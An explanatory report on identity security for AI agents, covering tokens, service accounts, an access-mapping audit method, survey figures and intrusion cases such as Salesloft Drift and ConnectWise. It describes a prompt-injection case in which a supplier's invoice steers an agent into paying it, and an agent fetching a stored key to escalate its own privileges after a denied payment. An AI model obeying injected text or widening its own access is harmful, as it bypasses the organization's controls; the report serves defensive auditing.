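# Identity security for AI systems: API tokens, service accounts, privilege escalation and agent impersonation

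## The identities, credentials and permissions an AI system uses

Identity security is the part of computer security that covers who or what may act in a system, how each party proves its identity, and what it may then do. It has usually dealt with people who log in with passwords. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other services, make identity security harder because an agent seldom acts under a single identity. For example, a user types a request into a chat window, and the program behind the window calls a model that another company hosts. The model's output includes a request for a document, which a third program fetches from a cloud service. Each step can use a different proof of identity, and the cloud service often gets no record of who typed the request.

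A *principal* is anything a system can identify and give permissions to, such as a person, program or agent. A *credential* is what a principal presents to prove its identity or its right to act, such as a key, token or certificate. The *identity chain* is the sequence of principals and credentials from the person who makes a request to the system that carries it out. Many of the security problems in AI systems start when a later link in this chain can do more than the person who made the request.

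*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat AI agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings used by several programs or people. These figures are second-hand and are best read as rough estimates. Sharing a key makes it harder to tell which program made a request, because the log shows every program using that key as the same caller.

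### Identification, authentication and authorization

Logging in combines identification, authentication and authorization. Identification means claiming a name or account number, authentication means proving that the claim is true, and authorization means deciding what the principal may do. Similarly, at a hotel, the booking carries a name, the passport shows that the guest is the person on the booking, and the key card opens only one room.

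The digital identity *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinctions more strictly. An identifier belongs to one entity and is never reassigned to another in the same context. Authentication means proving control of the authenticators tied to an account, and authorizing means deciding to grant access. These definitions assume a human user.

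In software, a credential can grant permissions without identifying the person or program using it. Anthropic's *Authentication* documentation describes an older type of key for its Claude models that works this way. The key belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account, and keeps working after the employee who created it has left. Anthropic now encourages customers to use keys that belong to a named user or service account and stop working when that identity leaves the organization.

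How all this should apply to agents is still unsettled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and what would count as strong authentication for an agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the problem. By September 2026 the group had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), as the basis for its own draft.

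### Keys, tokens and accounts

An *API key* is a fixed secret string that lets whoever holds it call a service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) The provider issues the key, typically through a web page, and the customer's program sends it with every request. The customer chooses how long the key lasts. Anthropic offers 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or "Never", and the choice is final. If the key leaks before it expires, the main remedy is *revocation*, which means ending a credential's validity early. Someone who steals a model API key can run the model at the owner's expense. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns of unexpected charges, a used-up quota, interrupted service and loss of data.

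An API key usually works as a *bearer token*, which anyone can use without proving that they are its rightful holder. A hotel key card works the same way. Any issuer can create bearer tokens and choose how long they last. Until a token expires or the issuer revokes it, a thief can do everything with it that the owner can. The alternative is a sender-constrained token, which works only with a private key held by its rightful holder.

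An *access token* is a credential that expires at a set time and grants specific permissions for a specific service. An *identity provider* is the service that authenticates principals and issues their tokens. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is the current draft of the main standard for giving programs limited access. Under it, the issuer chooses an access token's lifetime, which is expected to be short so that a leak does limited damage. The access tokens that Anthropic issues to iPhone and Mac apps last one hour. A thief who copies one after forty minutes can use it for twenty minutes, and only for the one type of request it permits.

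A *refresh token* lets a program get a new access token without making the person log in again each time a short-lived one expires. The identity provider may issue one alongside the access token. The program keeps the refresh token and sends it only to the identity provider, when it needs a new access token. Hardt and colleagues again leave the lifetime to the issuer; one of their examples is a refresh token that stays valid as long as the program uses it at least once every seven days. A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because the thief can use it to obtain one access token after another. If the program has its own credentials, however, it must present those too, so the thief would need both.

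A *service account* is an account that software uses in place of a person. Microsoft calls its version a service principal. An administrator usually creates the account, though Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* notes that some Google services create default ones automatically. The account lasts until someone disables or deletes it. A program that authenticates as a service account has access to everything the account may reach, so a thief who steals a credential for the account gets the same access. Google Cloud also stresses that a service account is both a principal that holds permissions and a resource on which other principals can hold permissions. An employee with no right to open a database may therefore have the right to act as a service account that can open it.

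Software that uses a service account must still authenticate, and a stored key has the same weaknesses as an API key. *Workload identity*, an identity that a platform issues to a running program after checking where and how it runs, removes the stored secret. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a credential service that gives each program its credential early in the program's life and renews it automatically. Because some programs run for a fraction of a second and others for years, the draft sets no single credential lifetime and calls only for a limited one. A thief who steals a bearer token can reuse it elsewhere until it expires, whereas a credential tied to a private key can't be used without that key.

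Anthropic and OpenAI both accept workload identities for calls to their models. The customer's program presents a token from a provider it already uses, such as its cloud platform, and receives a short-lived access token in exchange. Anthropic warns that most of the benefit is lost if someone steals a permanent secret that can produce the first token.

### How a program gets permission from a user

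Before OAuth, a person who wanted a budgeting app to read a bank account had to give the app the bank password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, listed what followed from this. The app had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the customer could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other app too. OAuth replaced the shared password with a token made for the purpose. With the budgeting app as the example, an authorization runs like this:

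1. The app sends the customer's browser to the bank's identity provider with a request that states which permissions it wants and where it will use them.
2. The customer logs in at the identity provider and approves the request. The app never sees the password.
3. The identity provider sends the browser back to the app with an authorization code, a temporary credential that is good only for obtaining a token.
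4. The app sends the code straight to the identity provider, together with its own credentials if it has any, and receives an access token and perhaps a refresh token. OAuth 2.1 also requires a one-time secret at this step, linked to the request in step 1, so that someone who intercepts the code cannot exchange it.
5. The app presents the access token to the bank's transaction service, which checks it and returns the data.

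The *scope* of a token is the set of permissions written into it, such as "read transactions". OAuth doesn't define any scopes, so each identity provider defines its own. The provider may grant less than the app requested, and the receiving service has to enforce the scope in the token. An app can't request a narrower scope than the provider has defined. If the only scope available is "read invoices", the app can't request access to just one region's invoices.

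The *audience* is the service for which the token is valid. Suppose the budgeting app also talks to a tax service. If the tax service could present the app's bank token at the bank, the customer would have unknowingly given the tax service access to the account. A bank token has the bank as its audience, and a service should refuse any token whose audience is a different service.

### The layers of an agent system

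South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent calling an outside service is, to that service, another client application. The *orchestrator* takes the place of the budgeting app. It is the software that runs an agent, calls the model and passes its requests to tools and other agents. In the usual design, the model only produces text, such as a request to open a certain invoice. The orchestrator holds the credentials and turns that text into an actual call.

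The call often goes to a *tool server*, a service that offers an agent actions or data. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, the orchestrator must name the tool server when it requests a token. The tool server must reject any token that has a different audience, and it must not pass on the tokens it receives. These rules don't cover every tool server, because authorization is optional in MCP and a tool server on the user's own machine is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead. The tool server also needs another credential to reach the system that holds the data. South found in 2025 that developers often built this last connection in their own way because there was no full standard.

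An invented example combines these layers. Dana is a clerk who may read only the North region's invoices. Her company gives her an invoice assistant. The assistant's orchestrator has a service account that can read invoices from all four regions. The orchestrator calls a hosted model with an API key, and it can start a second agent, the payments agent, which can pay invoices of up to €10,000. This software runs under a cloud role, a named set of permissions that the cloud provider attaches to running software. The role can read a store of 12 secrets, such as passwords and keys for other systems.

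| Hop | Credential | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to the orchestrator | Her company login | Reading North invoices |
| Orchestrator to the model API | API key | Running the hosted model |
| Orchestrator to the invoice tool server | Access token for the orchestrator's service account | Reading invoices of all four regions |
| Orchestrator to the payments agent | Access token for the orchestrator's service account | Starting the agent |
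| Payments agent to the payment system | The payments agent's own access token | Paying invoices of up to €10,000 |
| The software to the cloud service | Short-lived credential for the cloud role | Reading the 12 secrets |

Dana's login takes her as far as the orchestrator. Beyond that point, her own permissions don't apply unless someone has written a check into the software. If the orchestrator fetches whatever she asks for, she can read data from four regions. Her *effective authority*, which is everything she can do directly or through other principals, is then larger than the permissions on her account, even though every credential in the table is genuine and does what its issuer intended.

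The missing rule is *attenuation*, which means that each transfer of authority may narrow the permissions but never widen them. It also matters whose identity the invoice system receives. In *delegation*, a principal acts for another under a credential that names both, here Dana and the assistant. In *impersonation*, it acts under the other's identity, so the receiver cannot tell the two apart. The orchestrator in the invented example does neither, and presents only a service account to the invoice system.

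### What separates an agent from earlier automation

Companies have long run software under service accounts, and a nightly script that copies invoices between folders also has an identity chain. Because the script does the same thing every night, an administrator can read its code, list the permissions it needs and grant exactly those. An agent, however, receives a goal and chooses its actions at run time. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can give an agent the least privilege its work requires when nobody can fully predict that work at deployment, and they leave the question open. Better authentication does not answer it because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, workload identity proves that a trusted program is running but does not guarantee what the program will do next.

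The instructions an agent receives are also looser. South contrasts a button click, a clear and recordable sign of what the user wants, with a scanned invoice accompanied by a spoken command. The agent has to infer from the invoice and command what the user has authorized.

*Prompt injection* is text placed in an agent's input that the agent then treats as instructions. In the direct form, the person using the agent types it. In the indirect form, an outsider puts it in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool's reply. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the parts it should obey.

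Suppose a supplier sends Dana's company an invoice for €9,000 that includes, in small print, an instruction for the assistant to have it paid at once. Dana asks the assistant for a summary. If the model follows the instruction, the orchestrator starts the payments agent, and the payment system receives a valid, unexpired token with the right audience and scope for a sum under the limit. Every identity check passes, although the supplier has stolen no credentials and has no account at the company.

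Security engineers call a program in the orchestrator's position a *confused deputy* when it has more authority than its caller and the caller leads it to use that authority on the caller's behalf. The caller then gains permissions beyond those it was granted, which is called *privilege escalation*. Dana would escalate her privileges in the same way, perhaps without noticing, if she asked for "all overdue invoices" and got those of four regions. An agent may also escalate its own privileges with no outsider involved. If a payment fails for lack of permission and one of the 12 secrets is a key that would allow it, an agent trying to finish its task may fetch the key and try again, whereas the nightly script would have stopped with an error message.

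## Mapping who can act as whom

Several people at Dana's company each gave the assistant a permission that looked reasonable on its own. Together, those permissions let a clerk reach the payment system, which nobody had decided to allow. A reviewer checking one account at a time would approve all of them. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on permissions in Amazon's cloud, describes this weakness in the usual auditing tools, which list what each principal may do but not what several can do in combination. Working that out requires a map of the principals and the links between them. The map takes five steps to build, and for a system as small as Dana's it fits on one sheet of paper.

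### Step 1: List every credential

For each credential, the list needs six entries:

- the issuer, who can revoke it
- the holder, meaning the program or person that presents it
- the human owner, who can say whether anyone still needs it
- the scope
- the lifetime
- the date of last use, which helps to pick out credentials that nobody would miss

The list starts with the records that the identity provider, the cloud platform and the model provider keep of what they have issued. Those records often omit agents that employees set up on their own. *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap* (Schneider, 2026) describes a typical company whose registry of service accounts has perhaps hundreds of careful entries and none for its AI agents. Three further searches help fill the gaps.

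When an employee connects an AI note-taking tool to a work calendar, they approve an OAuth request, and the tool may keep its access long after they stop using it. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 log these approvals. To find forgotten grants, Schneider recommends searching the logs for AI tools with broad scopes and no owner. Each such tool belongs on the map as a principal, even though another company runs it.

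Auditors can also search files for keys. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. The search should cover more than source code, since Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, reports that 43% of the exposed secrets found by the security company Entro were elsewhere, for example in build logs, project management tools and chat messages. Scanning software can look for strings that match known key formats. For each key it finds, the auditor should note who can open the file, because all of those people effectively hold the key.

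The last search is for unregistered agents. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey with 418 responses by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The title slightly overstates the result, since 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year but may not still have had one. The survey is more useful for where the agents turned up, which was most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language model platforms with their custom assistants and plugins (47%), and developer-created workflows and office software with built-in automation (40% each). Schneider adds a check of the cloud platform for service principals created in the past year. Network traffic to model providers is another clue, since most agents have to call a hosted model.

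### Step 2: Draw the links between principals

On the map, each principal is a point, and an arrow (called an edge in graph theory) from A to B means that A can use B's permissions. This commonly happens in three ways. A may be allowed to *act as* B, as when a developer has the right to run programs under a service account. A may be able to *obtain a token for* B from an identity provider. Or A may be able to *read the secret of* B, such as a password in a shared folder.

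*TAC* (2023), a paper on detecting privilege escalation in the cloud, gives a small example. A service runs under Role 2, which has no permission to read the company's stored files but can assume Role 1, which does. Someone who checked only the service and Role 2 for file access would miss that the service can reach the files through Role 1.

Some permissions let their holder create new links. *CloudLens* (2024) models these permissions separately, as the right of one identity to add a permission for itself or another identity. It is safest to draw the new link as if it already existed, because the holder can create it at any time.

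Software can draw part of the map. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, built a program that reads an agent's source code and extracts its agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules, and the connections between them. In their example, a research agent has only a web search tool but can hand work to a second agent, which can send email subject to an approval rule. The two share a memory, so text from a web page could influence an email. Across 5,399 real programs, AgentFlow found 238 risky paths from a prompt to a powerful tool. Because a model's choices vary between runs, the program includes every path the code permits, even if no run would take it. It doesn't cover cloud roles or stored credentials, so an auditor has to add those by hand.

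### Step 3: Add everyone who can write what the agent reads

Unlike older access maps, the map of an agent system also needs an edge to each agent from anyone who can write text the agent reads, because that text could contain a prompt injection. For the invoice assistant, that means Dana, who types requests, and every supplier who sends an invoice.

Agents can steer one another in the same way. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) links one agent to another when the first can write to a place that the second reads. If two agents exchange messages directly, the link runs in both directions, even when one only gives orders and the other carries them out, because the result the second agent sends back may contain injected instructions. The payments agent therefore has a link back to the orchestrator, and anyone who can write what the payments agent reads, such as the reference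 on a bank transfer, may be able to influence both.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a formula that shows how much a map without text edges can miss. In its model, each agent has on average *c* technical links, such as shared credentials, and a compromise crosses each one with probability *q*. Each agent can also send text to *c′* others, and each of those does what a compromised agent asks with probability *p*. One compromised agent then leads on average to

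*cq* + *c′p*

further compromised agents. If the sum is below 1, the compromise dies out, and if it is above 1, it can spread through much of the group. Suppose that *c* is 2, *c′* is 4, and both probabilities are 0.2. The technical links alone give 0.4, which looks safe, but text raises the sum to 1.2. The model assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. That is doubtful where all the agents run on the same language model, since a message that fools one would probably fool the rest.

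### Step 4: Follow the edges

A principal's effective authority is everything it can reach on the finished map. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and permissions in agents, gives the equivalent definition from graph theory. If *A*(*q*) is the set of permissions attached to principal *q*, the effective authority of *p* is the union of *A*(*p*) and *A*(*q*) for every *q* reachable from *p* along the map's edges.

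To calculate it, the auditor starts with the principal's own permissions, follows each edge leading from that principal, adds the permissions at the other end and continues from there. New permissions can open new edges, because a newly readable secret may give access to another account, so the auditor repeats the search until a full pass adds nothing. The search always ends if the set of principals and permissions is fixed. Parisel points out that the question becomes hard to decide in general once principals can pass rights around without restriction, a result due to Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman. Drawing those possible links in advance, as in Step 2, avoids the problem but produces some false alarms.

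These are the edges for the invoice assistant, leaving out the payments agent's replies and the model API key, which adds only the right to run the model:

| From | Kind of edge | To | Permissions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Writes text read by | Orchestrator | None |
| Supplier | Writes text read by | Orchestrator | None |
| Orchestrator | Can obtain a token for | Its service account | Invoices of 4 regions |
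| Service account | Can start and instruct | Payments agent | Payments of up to €10,000 |
| Orchestrator | Can act as | Cloud role | None |
| Payments agent | Can act as | Cloud role | None |
| Cloud role | Can read | Secret store | 12 secrets |

Dana's request can reach the invoices of four regions, 12 secrets and the right to make payments. If each region and each secret counts as one permission, the total is 17, but her employer meant her to have only one. The supplier can reach the same 17 without an account at the company.

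The total is too high in one respect, because text edges don't always work. The model may ignore the supplier's instruction, and a supplier who got the assistant to open the South invoices would still need some way to see them. Parisel describes an agent's reach as exposure and doesn't claim that every path gives real control. The total is too low in two other respects. The 12 secrets open systems that the map doesn't yet include, and the €10,000 limit applies to each invoice, so ten invoices could move €100,000.

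### Step 5: Compare with what was meant, and rank the excesses

The next job is to write down each principal's intended authority beside its effective authority. Dana's excess is 16 permissions. To find out which link matters most, the auditor removes one edge at a time and repeats the search:

| Edge removed | Regions | Payment right | Secrets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
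| Orchestrator to cloud role | 4 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| Service account to payments agent | 4 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Orchestrator to service account | 1 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Cloud role to secret store | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Cutting Dana off from the orchestrator would reduce the total to 1, but she would lose her assistant. Of the other edges, removing the one from the cloud role to the secret store makes the largest difference, because it takes away 12 permissions and whatever access the secrets would have given. If the software turns out to need one of the secrets, the company can leave that one readable, which makes the total 6.

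Stopping the orchestrator from using the cloud role would not keep Dana's request from reaching the secrets, because the request can still go through the payments agent, which runs under the same role. This kind of indirect route is easy to miss without a map.

A simple count gives access to the South region's invoices the same weight as the right to spend money, so the excess permissions also need a ranking. Parisel proposes a distance between two actions based on their place in the organization. The auditor draws the company as a tree and finds the smallest unit that contains both actions. If that unit is *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2 to the power of −(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Parisel uses this distance to decide which links between agents deserve attention, but it can also rank Dana's excess permissions.

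Suppose all invoices belong to one unit inside the finance department, the payment system is elsewhere in finance, and the secret store belongs to IT. Before the sensitivity factor is applied, the distance between North and South invoices is 1/32, because they meet two levels below the top. North invoices are 1/8 from payments, which they meet one level down, and 1/2 from the secrets, which they meet only at the top. The sensitivity factor can at most double a distance, so the order is always secrets first, payments second and other regions last.

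The measure captures how far authority has moved from its purpose, but not how much harm an action would do. Parisel notes that two different operations on the same resource have a distance of zero. A company might reasonably put payments first, because an outsider can trigger them through an invoice and the money may be hard to recover.

### Checking the map against the logs

An auditor can check a map built from permissions against audit logs, which record what principals actually did. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating intrusions, describes how to build a second graph from logs alone. This graph connects two principals only where the log contains an explicit chain of roles, never because their names look related. If the log contains an action for which the map has no path, the map is missing an edge or a credential, and someone should find out which. If the map has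 a path that has not been used for months, the permission behind it may be unnecessary, although a rare job such as closing the year's accounts may depend on it.

Logs are little help with text edges, because a supplier who influences the assistant never logs in. They also can't distinguish callers that share a key. A harmless trial can settle some of these cases. Dana could ask the assistant for one South invoice while an administrator watches. If the invoice appears, the path exists, and the invoice system's log will show whether it recorded her name or only the service account. The payment path is better tried on a test copy of the system.

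The map also goes out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that what an agent can do depends on its tools, so adding a tool calls for a new map even if the agent's credentials stay the same. Some permissions exist only for a few hours, for instance while a team installs new software. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied a large organization's Microsoft cloud over time and found recurring patterns of escalation that no single snapshot would reveal. It makes sense to redraw the map after every new tool or role and keep the old versions for comparison.

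### Five poor practices to look for

Fisher and Galluzzo's post for NIST describes five habits that weaken identity security for agents. Each can serve as an audit question:

| Practice | Question to ask | Sign on the list or map |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Does anyone use a credential issued to someone else? | One credential with several holders |
| Static credentials | Which keys work for whoever has them, with no expiry or a distant one? | No end date, or edges from everyone who can open a file |
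| Broad access | Which permissions does the agent's task not require? | Effective authority far beyond the intended authority |
| Agents on local user accounts | Which agents run on an employee's computer under that employee's login? | A "can act as" edge from an agent to a person |
| Over-reliance on human approval | Which dangerous paths does only a person's click block? | A path that opens if the person always agrees |

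Dana's company clearly has the third problem. The fourth is often hard to spot, because agents on employees' own computers are difficult to keep in a central register and may never reach the list in Step 1. NIST worries that such an agent both impersonates the employee and gets all of the employee's access.

For the fifth question, the auditor can calculate effective authority a second time as if people approved every request, because people who see many requests start to approve them by reflex. NIST adds a less obvious risk involving the Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature, which allows an agent's user to be asked for more information in the middle of a task. Someone could misuse it to request a password, and the agent could then impersonate the user. An auditor should check that the company's own tools follow the protocol's warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

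Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and discussions with people in the field. They give no figures for how common the practices are, so those have to come from industry surveys, mostly by companies that sell identity security.

### How many machine identities there are

Security companies call the accounts and credentials that software uses "machine identities" or "non-human identities", and they often publish how many there are per human. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gives 82. Otsuka and colleagues quote 144, which comes from the Entro data that Cabra describes. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) puts the ratio a year earlier at 92. The most recent figure, 109, is from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026).

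| Machine identities per human | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | CyberArk, April 2025 | Survey of 2,600 security decision makers at organizations with 500 or more employees |
| 144 (92 a year earlier) | Entro Security, first half of 2025 | Analysis of 27 million identities in its customers' systems |
| 109, including 79 AI agents | Palo Alto Networks, March and April 2026 | Survey of 2,930 security decision makers |

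The figures of 82 and 109 come from managers' answers to a polling company, and few managers can know such a number exactly. Entro's evidence is better because it examined real systems, but those systems belonged to its own customers. Cabra says these organizations are already paying attention to the problem, so they may not be typical.

The definitions also differ. Palo Alto Networks counts secrets, certificates and tokens as identities, along with service accounts and agents, which mixes principals with their credentials. The invoice assistant has three machine principals: the service account, the payments agent and the cloud role. Under the broader definition, its 12 stored secrets would bring the total to 15 "identities".

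The three ratios are poor evidence of growth. The 2026 figure includes 79 agents per human, which leaves only 30 other machine identities. CyberArk's figure of 82 a year earlier doesn't count agents separately, but unless most of those 82 were already agents, the number of other machine identities per human would have fallen steeply. Such a drop is hard to reconcile with a survey by the training organization SANS, reported in ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, in which 76% of organizations said their use of non-human identities had grown. More likely, respondents relabelled existing accounts as agents or made rough guesses. The surveys do support the conclusion that software identities greatly outnumber people in large organizations, but a particular company can't use them to predict how many it will find.

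### How many agents share credentials, and who owns them

Otsuka and colleagues' figure of 45.6% for organizations that run agents on shared API keys needs correcting. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a secondary account, says more narrowly that 45.6% depend on shared keys for authentication *between agents*. This does not show how the same agents log in to databases or email. The figure comes from Gravitee, which sells a platform for managing agents, as its press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* mentions.

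Two other surveys found similar percentages for different practices. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 43% of organizations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, based on a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey with 228 responses. Strata (2026), which sponsored another Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that 44% relied on static API keys. An organization can use static keys without sharing them, or share service accounts without using static keys, so the three percentages don't confirm one another. They are also percentages of organizations, so a company with one badly configured agent counts as much as a company with a thousand.

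The same caution applies to the figures for agents with their own identity. Gravitee's figure was 21.9% and Baron's was 36%, but Baron's respondents could choose several answers. Of those respondents, 52% named workload or application identities and 31% said that agents acted under a human user's identity, so many organizations evidently use more than one method. Only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

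Ownership is no clearer. In Baron's survey, 28% of organizations named the security team as the main owner of agents' access, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the identity team. Another 9% had no clear owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the survey that Strata sponsored, found that 21% of organizations kept a real-time register of their agents and 8% had no register at all. In another Alliance survey, only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and the most common answer was that 26% to 50% of them did. Companies like these would have to leave the owner blank for many of the credentials on their list.

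## How intruders have moved from one identity to the next

An access map shows the routes open to an intruder as well as those open to staff. In most of the intrusions below, the attackers obtained one working credential, used it to reach a system that stored or trusted other credentials, and continued from there. Each intrusion also left unusual records in someone's log, and the first of these marks the earliest point at which a defender could have noticed.

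### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens that gave access to hundreds of companies' Salesforce data.

According to Salesloft, an intruder used its account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, between March and June 2025 to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' OAuth tokens. Google's threat analysts reported that the intruder used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more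 than 700 organizations.

Salesforce accepted these requests because the tokens were genuine and each customer had approved Drift. The thief then searched the copied records for credentials to the customers' other systems, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen records and replaced them all.

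The earliest sign of the intrusion was probably the guest user in Salesloft's GitHub account, but Drift's customers could not see it. The first sign visible to them came months later, when the intruders began using Drift's token to run large queries from unfamiliar internet addresses. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2025) reports that the security company Darktrace found unusual activity connected with the campaign among its customers.

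### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, traced its breach to an AI office assistant made by a small company, Context.ai. Vercel had never bought the tool, but one employee had connected it to a work Google account. Context.ai said that an intruder had entered its Amazon cloud environment in March and had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens. It added that the Vercel employee had signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

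According to Vercel, the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and reached some of the company's internal environments. There the intruder read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it starts and often include API keys. Vercel stores variables marked "sensitive" in a form that nobody can read back, and it found no evidence that the intruder obtained them. Customers whose other variables were exposed had to replace the keys in them.

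An auditor mapping a company's systems looks for forgotten grants like this one. The grant was the earliest record worth questioning, and it was made before anyone attacked Vercel. A map of Vercel's systems would have shown it as an edge from Context.ai to the employee's account.

### JADEPUFFER, also called Storm-3168

The attacker known as JADEPUFFER first became publicly known through an attack on a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. Such a server is an orchestrator and usually holds keys for the models and databases its agents use. The security company Sysdig documented the attack in July 2026, and The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) summarizes Sysdig's findings.

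JADEPUFFER got in through a known flaw in Langflow that let it run its own code on the server without a credential. An AI agent then collected credentials and used them to reach further systems. It encrypted the settings that a program called Nacos kept for other services, deleted the original database tables, and left a note demanding Bitcoin. Sysdig described this as the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish.

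The attacker later returned to the same Langflow server with a second ransomware program, ENCFORGE, which searches for nearly 180 file types, including trained models and training data. The earliest unusual record in this case would have been the request that exploited the flaw or, failing that, the first use of a Langflow credential from outside Langflow.

Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, Microsoft's report on the same attacker, describe a separate intrusion into a company's Azure cloud in early June 2026. It lasted about 18 hours and involved two compromised service principals from the same tenant, which is one customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The Hacker News gives the sequence:

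1. The first service principal listed virtual machines, subscriptions and other resources for close to 16 hours, in over 300 read operations.
2. The second began its own search 90 minutes after the first. It listed virtual machines and resource groups in two subscriptions within five seconds.
3. After about 16 hours, the second service principal listed the configuration stores of the company's web applications, probably to look for credentials.
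4. Soon afterwards it carried out more than 150 destructive or credential-collecting operations in 35 minutes. These included a burst of about seven minutes in which it tried to delete over 100 storage accounts.

Most of the storage deletions succeeded. The attacker also targeted a secret store, applications, virtual machines, several SQL databases and the locks that protect backups from deletion. Every attempt to delete an SQL database failed because the requests named an API version that Azure does not support for that kind of database. A corrected request might well have deleted them.

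The intrusion sped up sharply. The 300 reads averaged about one every three minutes, a rate a busy administrator could match. The 150 later operations averaged one every 14 seconds, and the storage deletions one every four seconds. By the time the activity looked like an attack, the company had minutes left to respond. The earliest warning was the first listing of resources, about 16 hours before the damage. That listing involved only reads, so it would not have triggered an alarm set for deletions.

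### ConnectWise, October 2026

ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies data from customers' Microsoft 365 accounts through an application that each customer has approved in its tenant. ConnectWise holds the application's credentials. Anyone who gains control of them can sign in to every tenant that has approved the application, without any user there having to log in.

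Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*, published on 21 October 2026, attributes the attack on this service to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). The user states a goal in ordinary language, and agents driven by a language model plan the steps and carry them out.

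According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group began the attack by trying passwords on 327 accounts at eight organizations from 10 to 14 October. It failed to log on more than 151,000 times and did not get into any account.

ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity in its network on 15 October. Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft* that two days later the company discovered someone had accessed application identities in its Cloud Backup environment. The intruder could use those identities to enter customers' tenants without guessing passwords.

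In some tenants the agents looked around, changed groups and privileged roles, and added new credentials to applications. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that the credentials were added to keep access open. The added credentials keep working after ConnectWise has secured its own, so each customer has to find and remove them. ConnectWise took Cloud Backup and several other services offline, and customers were still waiting for them a week after the first suspicious activity.

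The number of victims is uncertain. According to Microsoft, the group reached over 2,250 tenants with ARTEX and attempted 2,900 sign-ins a minute. But Kapko reports that 2,900 a minute was also the peak rate of failed logons in the earlier password campaign, so the figure may be of little use in judging the attack through ConnectWise.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) states that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. The version of the notice in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Microsoft has not said how many customers the group compromised, and it cautions that even a successful sign-in does not prove that data was stolen. The figure is best read as the number of tenants the group tried to enter.

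A customer's first unusual record was a sign-in by the ConnectWise application, on 15 October or soon after, from an address the application had never used. The eight organizations in the password campaign had a warning five days earlier. The group had guessed passwords from an address that ConnectWise shared on 16 October.

### Secrets on GitHub, October and November 2026

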